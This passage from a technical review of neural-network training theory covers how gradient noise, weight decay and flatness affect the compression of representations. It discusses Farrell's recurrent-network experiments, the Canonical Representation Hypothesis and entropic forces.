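| Apart, encoder ÷ 10, decoder × 10 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 5.35 | 2.63 |
| Merged at (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 25.05 | 2.24 |
| Merged at (0.6, 0.8), same decoder vector | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The second solution is much flatter than the third, although its representations haven't merged. The last column removes the dependence on scale by using the best division between encoder and decoder, and by this measure the merged pairs are flatter in this example. Such corrections have given mixed results in trained networks. Chen and colleagues found that flatter networks were generally less sensitive to their inputs among 181 pre-trained vision transformers, but only after they corrected both measures for scale. Two model families were clear exceptions.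 Relative flatness, another scale-free measure, showed no significant correlation with compression in their smaller networks.

The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes confident, so enlarging the logits makes a minimum look flat. The team therefore computed the transformers' sharpness with squared error, even though the models had been trained with cross-entropy.

### Noise and compression in recurrent networks

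Earlier experiments had linked noise to compression. Farrell's doctoral thesis, *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods* (2020), describes work on recurrent networks that led to *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues, 2022). Networks of 200 units saw an input for one time step and had to classify it nine steps later. The inputs came from 60 clusters, each randomly assigned one of two labels.

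In one version of the task, a linear boundary could already separate the classes in the input space, so classifying them did not require rearranging the inputs. Training still drew the hidden vectors of inputs with the same label together and moved the classes apart. A linear classifier fitted to the hidden vectors of 80% of the clusters could then label the remaining clusters perfectly, which was not possible before training.

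To test the role of noise, Farrell compared training on single examples with training on the full data set. Compression usually occurred only with single examples, but tanh networks trained with cross-entropy also compressed their representations without minibatch noise. Farrell suggests this may be because tanh levels off, which fits the later finding of Alleman and colleagues. The parity mergers of van Rossem and Saxe also follow from a theory without noise, so noise isn't necessary for inputs to come together.

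The thesis measures compression by effective dimensionality, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions of the representations. This measures merging only indirectly. For example, stretching a two-dimensional cloud of points along one axis, so that its variances go from 1 and 1 to 9 and 1, lowers the dimensionality from 2 to 1.22 without moving any points closer together.

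A short calculation shows how noise could compress flat directions. Add random noise with variance σ² to each weight of a linear decoder with one output. The average loss is then

½(v · h − y)² + ½σ²‖h‖².

The noise therefore acts like the earlier penalty on the length of the representation, with σ² in place of λ, and slowly closes gaps along flat directions.

Real gradient noise is less uniform than this. For a linear network with a special starting arrangement, Farrell calculated that two steps on single examples shrink, on average, the directions that the decoder doesn't use. The amount of shrinkage is proportional to the mean squared error and to η³, the cube of the learning rate. A learning rate ten times smaller therefore makes the effect a thousand times weaker, and a network that fits its data quickly may hardly compress at all. This could explain why the thesis found no significant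 compression in feedforward networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. The compression appeared only with optimisers that rescale the steps, such as Adam and RMSprop, which the calculation doesn't cover.

### The Canonical Representation Hypothesis

Weight decay contracts representations, while gradient noise can spread them out. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose that the balance between the two determines how representations are arranged at the end of training. Consider a layer h = Wx, where x is the output of the previous layer, and let g now be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to h. A step on this input with weight decay γ changes h by η(‖x‖²g − γh). If the average of hhᵀ has stopped changing, then to leading order

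0 = z(E[ghᵀ] + E[hgᵀ]) − 2γE[hhᵀ] + ηz²E[ggᵀ],

where E is the average over the data and z the average of ‖x‖². The first term is the effect of learning, the second is the contraction from weight decay, and the third is the expansion from noisy steps of finite size. The equation includes only the effect of each step on the input that produced it, so it leaves out the coupling between inputs.

If the weights have also settled at a local minimum, and the lengths of x and g vary little between inputs, the three matrices E[hhᵀ], E[ggᵀ] and WWᵀ become proportional. A matching relation holds for the layer's inputs, with WᵀW in place of WWᵀ. The Canonical Representation Hypothesis is the claim that all six of these pairwise alignments hold.

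The alignment between E[hhᵀ] and E[ggᵀ] is the one that matters for distances. It means that representations vary most in the directions that affect the loss most. If a direction never affects the loss, the gradient along it is zero, so the representations don't vary along it. Two inputs that would otherwise differ only in that direction therefore have the same representation. For a classifier that fits its data perfectly and whose output gradients vary equally in all directions, the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse.

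Ziyin and colleagues measured alignment as the correlation between the entries of two matrices. In the last two layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this correlation exceeded 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In a 100-million-parameter transformer, the alignment between representations and gradients was clearly above the 0.14 expected for random matrices of similar rank. Alignment was weaker in the convolutional layers of a network trained without labels. Ziyin and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and subtracted the mean before measuring, so their results describe the shape of the arrangement but not how far apart particular inputs are.

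More weight decay always improved the alignment in fully connected networks, as the theory predicts. Larger batches, which have less noise, improved alignment in later layers but reduced it in earlier ones. The theory can accommodate both results, because alignment requires noise to expand the representations but also requires the weights to settle, which noise prevents. Batch size is therefore a weak test of whether noise is the cause. Because of this conflict, the hypothesis also rarely holds exactly. When only some of the alignments hold, the theory predicts power laws between the matrices, and the transformer's early layers followed such laws.

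### Entropic forces

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang call the push from the gradient penalty an entropic force, by analogy with forces in physics that arise from randomness. Its main effect is to choose between solutions that the loss treats as equal. Exchanging scale between two layers of a ReLU network without biases, for example, leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the gradients. At a minimum of the loss with the penalty and weight decay γ included, any two layers i and j satisfy

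η(E‖gᵢ‖² − E‖gⱼ‖²) = 4γ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²),

where gᵢ is the minibatch gradient for the weights Wᵢ. Without weight decay, all layers end up with equally large gradients. With weight decay but infinitely small steps, they end up with equally large weights. In the two-factor model, both conditions give a² = b², but in larger networks they can lead to different distances.

As expected, the gradients of the layers in a two-layer ReLU network trained on images of digits became more balanced as the penalty fell, and this balance was unrelated to the loss. When the learning rate of a ResNet-18 dropped at epoch 100, its gradients grew. This fits the theory, because a smaller step size weakens the penalty on large gradients.

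For deep linear networks with noisy labels and no weight decay, the team proved that the solution the flow tends toward determines the representations in every hidden layer up to rotation and overall scale. The relative distances between the inputs' representations therefore depend on the data and the noise, not on the initial weights. In an experiment with six-layer networks, both linear and tanh, two networks trained on differently transformed digits arrived at the same arrangement of representations in every layer.

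These preferred solutions aren't always flat, because the penalty depends on the size of the noisy gradients, which matches the trace of the Hessian only if all outputs are equally noisy. Suppose a two-layer linear network has to copy two independent inputs of equal variance to two outputs, and the label noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and 0.1 on the second. By the team's formula, the trace ends up about 2.3 times its lowest possible value. With equal noise on both outputs, it would reach that lowest value.

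Unequal noise also changes the distances between representations. Minimising the penalty in this example makes the squared length of each input's representation proportional to the standard deviation of the noise on its output. Two inputs that differ by 1 in the noisy coordinate therefore end up about 3.2 times as far apart as two that differ by 1 in the cleaner one. This happens because noise on an output reaches the encoder through the decoder's weights. A smaller decoder weight for the noisy output reduces this effect, and the encoder needs a larger weight to compensate.

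When Ziyin, Xu and Chuang trained two-layer linear networks with two outputs, the minima became flatter as the noise on the outputs became more equal, and a deep nonlinear network showed the same trend. But in a run that ended in a sharp minimum, the penalty first fell and then rose while the curvature was still increasing. The first-order theory can't explain that last phase, because higher-order terms in the step size dominate when the loss is so steeply curved.
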